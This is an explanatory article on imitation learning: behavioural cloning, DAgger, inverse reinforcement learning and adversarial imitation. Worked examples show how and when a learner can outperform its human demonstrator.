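# Learning from human demonstrations: behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation, and when the learner beats the demonstrator

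## Demonstrations, policies and what it means to beat a demonstrator

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator is often a person steering a robot or game character by joystick, which roboticists call teleoperation. It can also be a hand-written program or a trained network (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

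The usual alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to specify that reward, and tasks such as driving or cooking are easier to demonstrate than to score. Cevher (2025), in the EPFL lecture *Imitation Learning*, gives this as the motive for the field and names ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle, among its first neural systems. Many papers call the demonstrator "the expert". The word is unfortunate, because demonstrators hesitate, make mistakes and hold wrong beliefs about the task. Doing better than such a teacher can mean more than one thing.

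### States, policies and the return identity

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. The learner picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. The demonstrations are a set of the demonstrator's trajectories. Some recordings, such as videos, show the states but not the actions, and *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods for that case.

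The return is the total reward over an episode. Most of the theory uses a discounted return, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Since the policy and the world both involve chance, comparisons between policies use the expected return, the average over many episodes.

One more object makes the comparison with a demonstrator exact. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

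ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γ^t P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. To get the expected return, one would add up, for every step and every state-action pair, the discount times the probability of the pair times its reward. The reward of a pair does not depend on the step, so the sum over steps can be done first, and what then multiplies r(s, a) is exactly ρ(s, a). Hence

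expected return = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

Some authors, including Burnwal and colleagues, multiply the measure by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution. The return is then the average reward under that distribution, divided by 1 − γ.

It follows that a policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator has the same return. The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even if the learner has never seen the reward or nobody has written it down. A learner that matches a skilled demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore does as well as the demonstrator, but it can't do better. To beat the demonstrator, a policy must have a different occupancy measure, and most differences don't improve the return.

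Ho and Ermon also restate an older result that, among policies that depend only on the current state, each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s. A learner that matches the demonstrator's measure exactly therefore copies the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits.

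A human demonstrator's actions can depend on what they did a moment ago. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved that, under mild conditions, for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected return. Individual episodes can still look different, and the spread of returns can differ too. For example, suppose a demonstrator always presses a button three times and then stops. With no discounting, the memoryless equivalent presses with probability 3/4 and stops with probability 1/4 at every step. It also makes three presses on average, but in some episodes it makes none and in others ten.

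### A choice between two routes

We can compare the methods with a small example. A driver at a fork must choose between two routes to the same destination. Route A has a return of 10 and route B has a return of 6. The fork is the only state and there are two actions, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of taking A. Its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p.

Two demonstrators drive this road. The noisy demonstrator prefers A but sometimes slips, taking A 7 times in 10. The occupancy measure is 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, so by the identity the mean return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The mistaken demonstrator believes B is the better road and takes A only 2 times in 10, for a mean return of 6.8. The best policy always takes A and returns 10, which is 1.2 more than the noisy demonstrator's mean and 3.2 more than the mistaken one's. A learner that does not see the returns sees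 only how often the demonstrator took A and B.

### Three ways to use the recordings

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions through supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. When the actions form a short list, training minimises the average of −ln π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, a penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to the demonstrator's action. For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common penalty is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Training requires no interaction with the environment. The best-known weakness is compounding error, in which early mistakes lead the policy into states that the recordings do not cover.

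Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind the demonstrator's behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts learning "how" the demonstrator solves a task with asking "why" the demonstrator behaves that way. In the common version that Cevher describes, the algorithm alternates between training a policy on its current estimate of the reward and adjusting that estimate so that the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher relative to the policy's. The resulting reward function can then be used to train a new policy, possibly under different conditions. The problem is ill-posed, since several rewards can make the same policy optimal (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

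Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The policy improves by reinforcement learning, with a high reward where the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. The discriminator then trains again on the new behaviour. GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon, is the best-known method of this kind. It requires no further work from the demonstrator, but Santana notes that it needs extensive trial and error, which is risky on physical machines and computationally demanding in simulation.

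The table shows what inputs each approach uses. It follows Cevher's table, with a column for the task reward, the score by which people will judge success. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an interactive extension of cloning, is included for contrast. In DAgger, the learner acts, and the demonstrator then supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached.

| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Access to the environment | Further queries to the demonstrator | Task reward |
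|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Usually, to start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, or a model of it | No | No |
| Adversarial imitation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last column is the same in every row. In their basic forms, these methods train without access to the score used to evaluate them. The only exceptions are variants such as the hybrid reward, which mixes the task reward into the imitation reward.

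### Senses of "outperform"

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines two tests. A policy goes beyond the demonstrator if its expected return exceeds the average return of the recorded demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest return among them. At the fork, a learner of the noisy demonstrator passes the first test if it takes A more than 7 times in 10, but no policy can pass the second, because a single recorded trip by A has already scored 10. The second test compares an average with a single result, so when returns depend partly on luck, one lucky demonstration can score higher than any policy could average.

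The average of the recordings can also differ from the demonstrator's long-run average. About one in nine sets of ten trips by the mistaken demonstrator contains no A, and the recorded mean is then 6 instead of 6.8.

With several demonstrators, a learner can beat their average without beating the best of them. If we pool equal numbers of trips from the two drivers at the fork, the mean return is 7.8, so a policy with a return of 8 beats the average but does worse than the noisy driver. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) claims to learn a policy that can outperform even the best demonstrator.

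In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy that does at least as well as each demonstration on every cost feature separately, not just better on average. In a simulated moon landing, that means landing closer to the pad and also rotating less on the way down. Such a landing is better under any cost that puts positive weight on those features, so nobody has to know how the demonstrator would trade one against the other.

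A learner can also beat its demonstrator on speed, which is especially important in robotics. According to *EgoSpeedUp* (2026), teleoperators work slowly because they prioritise precision and success over speed, and policies that imitate them copy their slow pace along with their skill. Training only on the fastest demonstrations helps less than their speed would suggest. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), the fastest episodes of the DROID robot dataset ran at 1.5 times the overall pace, but a policy trained on them alone was only 1.07 times faster than one trained on the full dataset. Methods that retime the motion do better. *SAIL* (2025) reports execution up to 3.2 times faster than the demonstrations on real robots, and *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports policies up to 3 times faster while maintaining task completion.

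Whether a faster policy has a higher return depends on how the reward treats time. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, slow and quick successes have the same return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, success at step 200 gives a return of about 0.13, and success at step 100 gives about 0.37, nearly three times as much.

Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, can change independently of speed. *π*0.6* (2025), a study of robots that keep learning from their own practice, measures both success rate and throughput, the number of successful executions per hour. On its laundry task, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly raised throughput. *RL-100* (2025) reports success rate, time to completion and robustness to new objects and starting positions as separate results, and includes human teleoperators among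 its comparisons. Success rate also depends on the conditions of the test. A policy may match its demonstrator at the usual pace but succeed less often when the task has to run faster or slower, so *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares the two at the same series of speeds.

Brown and colleagues observe that some people are good at a task in person but struggle to perform it through a robot. A policy that beats a teleoperator may therefore still be slower and less reliable than the same person working by hand.

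Last, a learner may do well on tasks that nobody demonstrated. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider demonstrators that are slow, specialised algorithms, where a network that imitates one can handle problems far larger than the algorithm could practically solve. This is an advantage, but it is hard to say that the learner beats the demonstrator on return, because the demonstrator has no score on the larger problem unless somebody runs it there.

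### Why similarity cannot be the yardstick

Every sense of beating the demonstrator above requires a measure of success that is independent of the demonstrator. Similarity to the demonstrator needs no task reward and is available directly from training, but the demonstrator scores perfectly on it by definition, so a learner can at most tie. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis similarly note that the objective of imitation learning is designed to replicate behaviour and generally not to surpass it.

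Similarity also can't be used to rank learners that don't match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose two learners imitate the mistaken demonstrator, who drives A 2 times in 10. One never takes A and gets a return of 6, while the other takes it 4 times in 10 and gets 7.6. Both differ from the demonstrator by 2 trips in 10, so they get the same similarity score, although the first does worse than the demonstrator and the second does better. A learner that always takes A has the lowest similarity of any possible policy and the highest return. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, so even a perfect imitation of their driving can perform badly.

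Using a task reward raises the question of whose reward it should be. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps without success, to maximise the true reward. Shah and colleagues doubt that people work this way, and suggest that a demonstrator often settles for an acceptable result, so a novice who lands the craft without crashing may be content with a slow and jerky descent. A learner that lands more smoothly then beats the novice by the designer's score, but on something the novice may not have cared about.

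The reverse case, where the mistake is in the score, is more troubling. Suppose the driver takes B because A runs past a school at closing time, and the scores of 10 and 6 count only minutes. A learner that switches to A then scores higher without choosing a better route. The two-route example avoids this problem by assuming that 10 and 6 include everything that matters. In practice, a claim that a learner has beaten its demonstrator is only as reliable as the reward used to measure it. If a policy scores higher but behaves very differently from a competent person, that is a reason to check the reward again.

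## The case for copying actions directly

Behavioural cloning needs only recorded states and actions, with no environment, reward function or discriminator. Because the training is ordinary supervised learning, engineers can use standard tools and check progress on held-out recordings, without having to run a half-trained policy on a real system such as a car.

Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010) gave a theoretical version of this argument. Algorithms that infer a reward usually run reinforcement learning as a subroutine, so they inherit its difficulties with exploration and large state spaces, even though good demonstrations ought to make a problem easier. They also tend to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas cloning assumes nothing about the reward's form.

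### A van that learned to steer

Behavioural cloning is usually traced to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering curvature. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used human demonstrations instead. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes, while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. It could then steer along roads it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The network controlled only the steering, so the extra speed doesn't mean it had learned to drive better than the person.

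Pomerleau also identified the main weakness of the method. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of recovering from the edge. He created these examples by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and correcting the steering label for each shift. This worked because the right correction is easy to calculate from the geometry of a road. In most tasks, it is not easy to calculate.

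### What the log loss learns

The average penalty that cloning minimises for a short list of actions is known as the log loss:

L(π) = −(1/N) · Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ), summed over the N recorded state-action pairs.

At the fork, the noisy demonstrator takes route A 7 times in 10. If the learner takes A with probability p, its average log loss on a large set of recordings is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. The clone reproduces the 70:30 split, and its expected return is 8.8, the same as the demonstrator's. A policy that always takes A would return 10, but its log loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the recorded trips by route B.

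Training with a different penalty can give a worse result than reproducing the split. Suppose the learner outputs a steering angle, with −1 for the road to A and +1 for the road to B, and training minimises the squared error. The best single prediction is the average, 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, which steers the car between the two roads. Pomerleau saw a related problem in the first ALVINN. At a fork, the network could output two very different directions, and the steering command often oscillated between them. A policy for continuous actions therefore needs to be able to represent several distinct choices.

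### How small errors compound

Cloning trains a policy on the states the demonstrator visited, but the policy must act in states its own actions lead to. Suppose a car drives along a mountain road for 100 steps and earns 1 point for each step it stays on the road. The cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of a wrong turn at each step, so it is 99.9% accurate on the demonstrator's states.

The first wrong turn takes the car onto the verge, where the demonstrator never drove. The policy has no relevant examples there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further from the road. In the worst case the car never gets back and scores nothing for the rest of the episode, so a slip at step 10 loses 91 points. The expected loss over the whole episode is then about 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 if each slip lost only one point. Over 200 steps the expected loss is about 18.8 points,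 nearly four times as much, because there are more chances to slip and more points to lose after each one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound on this effect:

shortfall in return ≤ reward range × horizon × per-step error.

The reward range is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards for an episode, and the horizon is the number of steps. The per-step error is the probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits. On the mountain road, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A disagreement can lower the total by at most 100 points, so the average shortfall is at most 10 points.

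When every step can earn a point, the reward range grows with the horizon, and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. If the only reward is 1 point for arriving, the range stays at 1 and the bound is 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the quadratic bound is tight, since in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

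### Asking the demonstrator again

The same paper introduced DAgger, in which the demonstrator supplies the missing examples by labelling the states that the learner reaches with the actions the demonstrator would take. Each round adds these new state-action pairs to the old ones and trains a new policy on all of them. In some versions the demonstrator also takes control some of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

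How much this helps depends on recoverability, which measures how well the demonstrator could rescue the situation after one mistake by the learner. Suppose the learner takes a single wrong action and the demonstrator acts from then on. If this never costs more than u compared with having the demonstrator act throughout, the bound becomes

shortfall in return ≤ u × horizon × per-step error,

with the error now measured on the learner's own states. If a driver can always get back on the road at a cost of 5 points, the mountain-road bound falls from 10 to 0.5. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger's full guarantee also has a small additional term, and it requires a number of training rounds that grows with u and the horizon. The error can be small only if some available policy fits all the collected examples well.

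Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, using a human to demonstrate the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings did not show how to get free. DAgger learned to get free after its own policies got stuck and the planner labelled those states.

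DAgger's gain over cloning was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a mistake only gives the learner one wrong letter as a clue to the next. Cloning identified 83.6% of characters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. DAgger's disadvantage is that it makes more work for the demonstrator. A planning program can easily label thousands of states, but a person has to keep labelling them for as long as training continues.

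### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged the view that cloning needs this help on long tasks by analysing whole episodes. The log losses of the actions in an episode add up to −ln of the probability that the policy would choose that sequence of actions in the recorded states. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded action sequences most probable.

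A simplified case shows why the horizon can drop out. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The learner chooses among M deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Consider a candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction q of episodes. The chance that it agrees with all n recorded episodes is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). A single disagreement makes its log loss infinite and rules it out. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate departs from the demonstrator in at most a fraction ln(M/δ)/n of episodes. The shortfall in return is then at most

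reward range × ln(M/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ = 0.01, the fraction is about 0.018. If the reward range is 100, the shortfall is at most about 1.8. The formula does not include the number of steps, so this bound is the same for episodes of 100 or 10,000 steps, provided the reward range stays at 100. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this form for much more general classes of policy, including neural networks, replacing ln M with a measure of the class's size.

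This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the per-step error as given, because longer recordings can reduce that error. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, all 100 examples from a 100-step episode help to identify it. The benefit disappears if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. With ten possible rules at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 candidates, so ln M is about 230 and grows in proportion to the horizon. If the reward range grows too, the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns, whereas with shared parameters the dependence is linear.

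Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in the worst case. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on favourable structure in the problem.

The error shrinks more slowly for stochastic demonstrators, who vary their actions in the same state. The main term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, and its size depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the return. At the fork, the noisy demonstrator's returns have a standard deviation of about 1.83. After 100 recorded trips, the clone's error in estimating the 70:30 split typically changes its expected return by 1.83/√100, or about 0.18. Halving that error takes 400 trips. If the two routes had equal returns, misestimating the split would not change the clone's expected return.

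Foster and colleagues tested whether the horizon matters in practice by training clones on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They normalised the rewards so that longer episodes did not have a larger range. In Walker2d the shortfall from the demonstrator did not depend on the horizon, and in BeamRider it decreased slightly as the horizon grew. They also experimented with language generation, where each token (a word or part of a word) is an action and the preceding text is the state. The Walker2d and BeamRider results support the theory, but two simulated tasks can't show how often real problems meet its conditions.

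The most demanding condition is that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, or something very close to it. The kart-racing learner probably did not meet it, because its steering was a linear function of the pixels in a small image, and a human driver is unlikely to steer that way. This may explain why more laps did not help. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the condition fails, log-loss cloning can multiply the mismatch between the demonstrator and the best available policy by a factor roughly proportional to the horizon. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) adds that the effect of the horizon depends on how one measures the distance between the two policies.

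*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) concludes that if the learner has to make some mistakes, it needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. Cloning can also fail when the demonstrator acts on information hidden from the learner. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, the learner's error can grow exponentially with the horizon.

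### Better demonstrators are easier to copy

A skilled demonstrator obviously gives the learner a better policy to copy. Syed and Schapire proved that the copying itself can also require less data. Their learner is a deterministic policy that disagrees with the demonstrator with probability at most ε at each step. For a task of H steps with a reward of at most Rmax per step, they show that the shortfall is at most

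2 · √ε · H² · Rmax for any demonstrator, and

4 · ε · H³ · Rmax + Δ for a demonstrator whose expected return is Δ below the best possible.

The first bound depends on √ε, while the second depends on ε. Halving the first bound therefore requires cutting the error rate to a quarter, whereas halving the error rate is enough to halve the second if the demonstrator is optimal (Δ = 0). With 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 per step and an error rate of 0.0001, the first bound is 2 and the second is 0.4 + Δ. However, the second bound grows faster with the horizon, so it is an improvement only when the error rate is already very small. At the mountain road's error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, both bounds exceed the total reward available, so neither is useful.

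Syed and Schapire explain the result with an optimal demonstrator who chooses at random between two actions in every state. A deterministic learner can pick only one of them, so it disagrees with the demonstrator half the time. But both actions must be optimal because the demonstrator is, so the learner's policy is optimal too. Disagreeing with a good demonstrator is often harmless because the actions the demonstrator chooses between are nearly equal in value. The same reasoning applies to the analysis by Foster and colleagues, in which random choices between equally good actions add nothing to the term for stochastic demonstrators. A poor demonstrator's actions can differ greatly in value, so it matters more which one the learner copies.

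### A limit at the demonstrator's level

These theorems all limit how far a learner can fall below its demonstrator, but none guarantees that it will do better. In the simplified case above, the argument also limits the possible gain. If the clone departs from the demonstrator in at most 1.8% of episodes and the reward range is 100, its expected return can be at most 1.8 points above or below the demonstrator's. More recordings tighten both limits.

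A clone can still beat its demonstrator by luck. If the noisy driver happens to take A on 8 of 10 recorded trips, the clone learns to take A 80% of the time and averages a return of 9.2, compared with the driver's 8.8. With more recorded trips, the clone's return approaches 8.8. If the clone always took its most probable action, its return would rise to 10, but the same rule would lower the return of the mistaken driver's clone from 6.8 to 6. Recordings without returns don't show which of the two drivers the learner is copying.

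## The case for inferring the demonstrator's reward

Copying a demonstrator's behaviour leaves out their goal, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover as a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued that a reward describes a task better than a policy does, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

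### Why a reward can transfer better than a policy

Suppose a driver goes from home to the station every morning and turns left at a junction, because the left-hand road takes 10 minutes and the right-hand road takes 14. Then the council closes a bridge on the left-hand road. Every recording shows a left turn, so a behavioural clone still turns left and ends up at the closed bridge. A learner that has inferred that the driver wants to reach the station quickly can work out that it should now turn right. For this it needs an up-to-date map or some practice on the changed road network, but no new demonstrations.

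*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and must then drive on city streets. Imitation can be enough on the track, but on the streets the car needs a reward that it can optimise under new conditions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy, moved unchanged to a new environment, can behave in ways that make no sense there.

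A reward is also more compact than a policy, especially when the goal changes between episodes. On a map with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns from each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, and the same table works for every destination. A table of policies needs 3,000 entries for each of the 1,000 destinations, or 3 million in all. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives this as a reason for learning rewards. The system can compute the reward of each road once, store it, and answer each request with a fast graph search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

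The inferred reward transfers well only if it is the right one, and a liking for left turns would explain the driver's left turns equally well. Recording the same driver on a day when traffic makes the left-hand road slower would help distinguish the two explanations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards can transfer if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state). Its method chooses the dynamics in which to request the next demonstration, which reduces the number of demonstrations it needs.

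Ng and Russell's algorithms search for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. For a candidate reward that depends only on the state, V(s) is the discounted return that the demonstrator would collect from state s onwards. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the average V of the next state is at least as high after the demonstrator's action as after any other. These conditions are linear in the reward, so linear programming can find a reward that meets them all. A reward of zero everywhere also meets them, so Ng and Russell prefer rewards that create a wide gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, and they penalise large rewards.

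People rarely act optimally in every state, and Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use an inferred reward without having to get it right. Their main example was highway driving, in which a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and much else. They could drive competently themselves, but did not believe they could write down how much each consideration should count. They assumed instead that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

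R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Each feature φᵢ is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weights are unknown, and their absolute values sum to at most 1. The demonstrator tries to maximise this reward but need not succeed.

The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted totals of the features:

μᵢ(π) = expected value of Σₜ γ^t φᵢ(sₜ).

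Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of their totals, w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π). A learner that matches the demonstrator's k totals therefore has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. These totals are much less to match than the full occupancy measure.

To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly guesses a reward and solves for the best policy under it:

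1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The weights, taken as a vector, can have a length of at most 1.
3. If the margin is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

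The learner then mixes the policies in the collection by picking one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. It sets the probability of picking each policy so that the average feature totals are as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

At the fork, the algorithm learns from the noisy demonstrator, who takes route A 7 times in 10. One feature is 1 on route A and the other is 1 on route B, so the demonstrator's totals are (0.7, 0.3). Suppose the first policy always takes B, with totals (0, 1). The weights that most favour the demonstrator over this policy are about (0.71, −0.71), with a margin of 0.99. The best policy under these weights always takes A, with totals (1, 0). No weights can now make the demonstrator beat both policies, so the algorithm stops. The mixture of the two policies closest to the demonstrator's totals takes A with probability 0.7, and its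 return is 8.8.

The guessed reward penalises route B, which is really worth 6 points, but the final policy still does exactly as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works the same way. If the learner's feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two returns differ by at most ε for any weights the assumption allows. Those include the true weights, so the learner doesn't have to find them.

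The automatic mixture returns 8.8, but the collection also contains the policy that always takes A, which returns 10. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could examine the collected policies and choose one, so someone who already knows that A is better could pick the one that always takes it.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm always stops, and they bounded the number of demonstrations it needs. To come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

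m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 point out of a maximum return of 10, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,000. This is a cautious worst-case figure, but it does not depend on the number of states. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

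### Experiments on a grid and a highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave rewards to a few of them. The learner did not know the rewards, but it had one feature for each block. It approached the demonstrator's return with far fewer demonstrations than a simple imitator needed. That imitator copied the demonstrator's action in cells covered by the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Two other imitators applied the same rule throughout each block and never reached the demonstrator's level, because the best move can vary within a block.

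The comparison somewhat favours inverse reinforcement learning. Its planner had an exact model of the grid, including the chance of a failed move, which the imitators did not use. The imitators also moved randomly in unfamiliar cells, where a modern neural network would generalise better.

The highway experiment used a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second, faster than the surrounding traffic. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The 15 features recorded the car's lane or side of the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection. The table shows the share of time the car spent in collision and the weight that the chosen policy's reward gave to collisions.

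| Style | Demonstrator in collision | Learner in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

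The learned weights generally make sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. The driver who ignores other cars collides as often as the one who returns to the road to hit them, but the learner gives collisions a weight near zero for the first driver and a clearly positive weight for the second.

Nobody wrote down a true reward for any driving style, so the experiment can't show how well the learner did by the demonstrator's standards. The researchers also chose features that could express the styles they planned to demonstrate. A learner without a collision feature, for example, could not have represented the nasty driver's aim directly.

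### When the direction of each feature is known

Matching also preserves the demonstrator's faults. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator but also "almost as badly".

A designer may not know how much speed matters compared with safety, but usually knows that more speed is good and more collisions are bad, other things being equal. To use this knowledge in their remedy, Syed and Schapire define every feature so that a higher value is better, for example by replacing collisions with the absence of collisions. The unknown weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to sum to 1.

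Learning becomes a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an adversary chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator. The learner therefore solves

maximise over policies π, the minimum over weights w, of w · (μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)).

Because the weights sum to 1, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gained least. The learner should therefore choose the policy whose smallest gain over the demonstrator is as large as possible.

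Suppose there are two good features and the demonstrator's totals are (4, 5). Three policies are available.

| Policy's totals | Gain over the demonstrator | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (6, 7) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (9, 3) | (5, −2) | −2 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature values, (4, 5). In the game, the learner chooses (6, 7), which beats the demonstrator by 2 for any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Mixing in either of the other policies would reduce the smallest gain across those weights. If the first feature has more than 4/7 of the weight, (9, 3) would score higher than (6, 7). The learner does not choose it because it can score below the demonstrator. With a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, (9, 3) scores 3.6 and the demonstrator scores 4.9.

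The learner can guarantee an improvement only if some policy or mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature. If (6, 7) were not available, any use of (9, 3) would lower the second feature, so the learner would stay at (4, 5). Apart from estimation errors, the learner never has to get a lower return than the demonstrator, because it can always match the demonstrator.

The gain requires knowing whether each feature is good or bad. If the designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for both features in the example changes the gains of (6, 7) to (2, 2, −2, −2), the smallest of which is −2. No policy can then have a positive smallest gain, so the learner matches the demonstrator as before.

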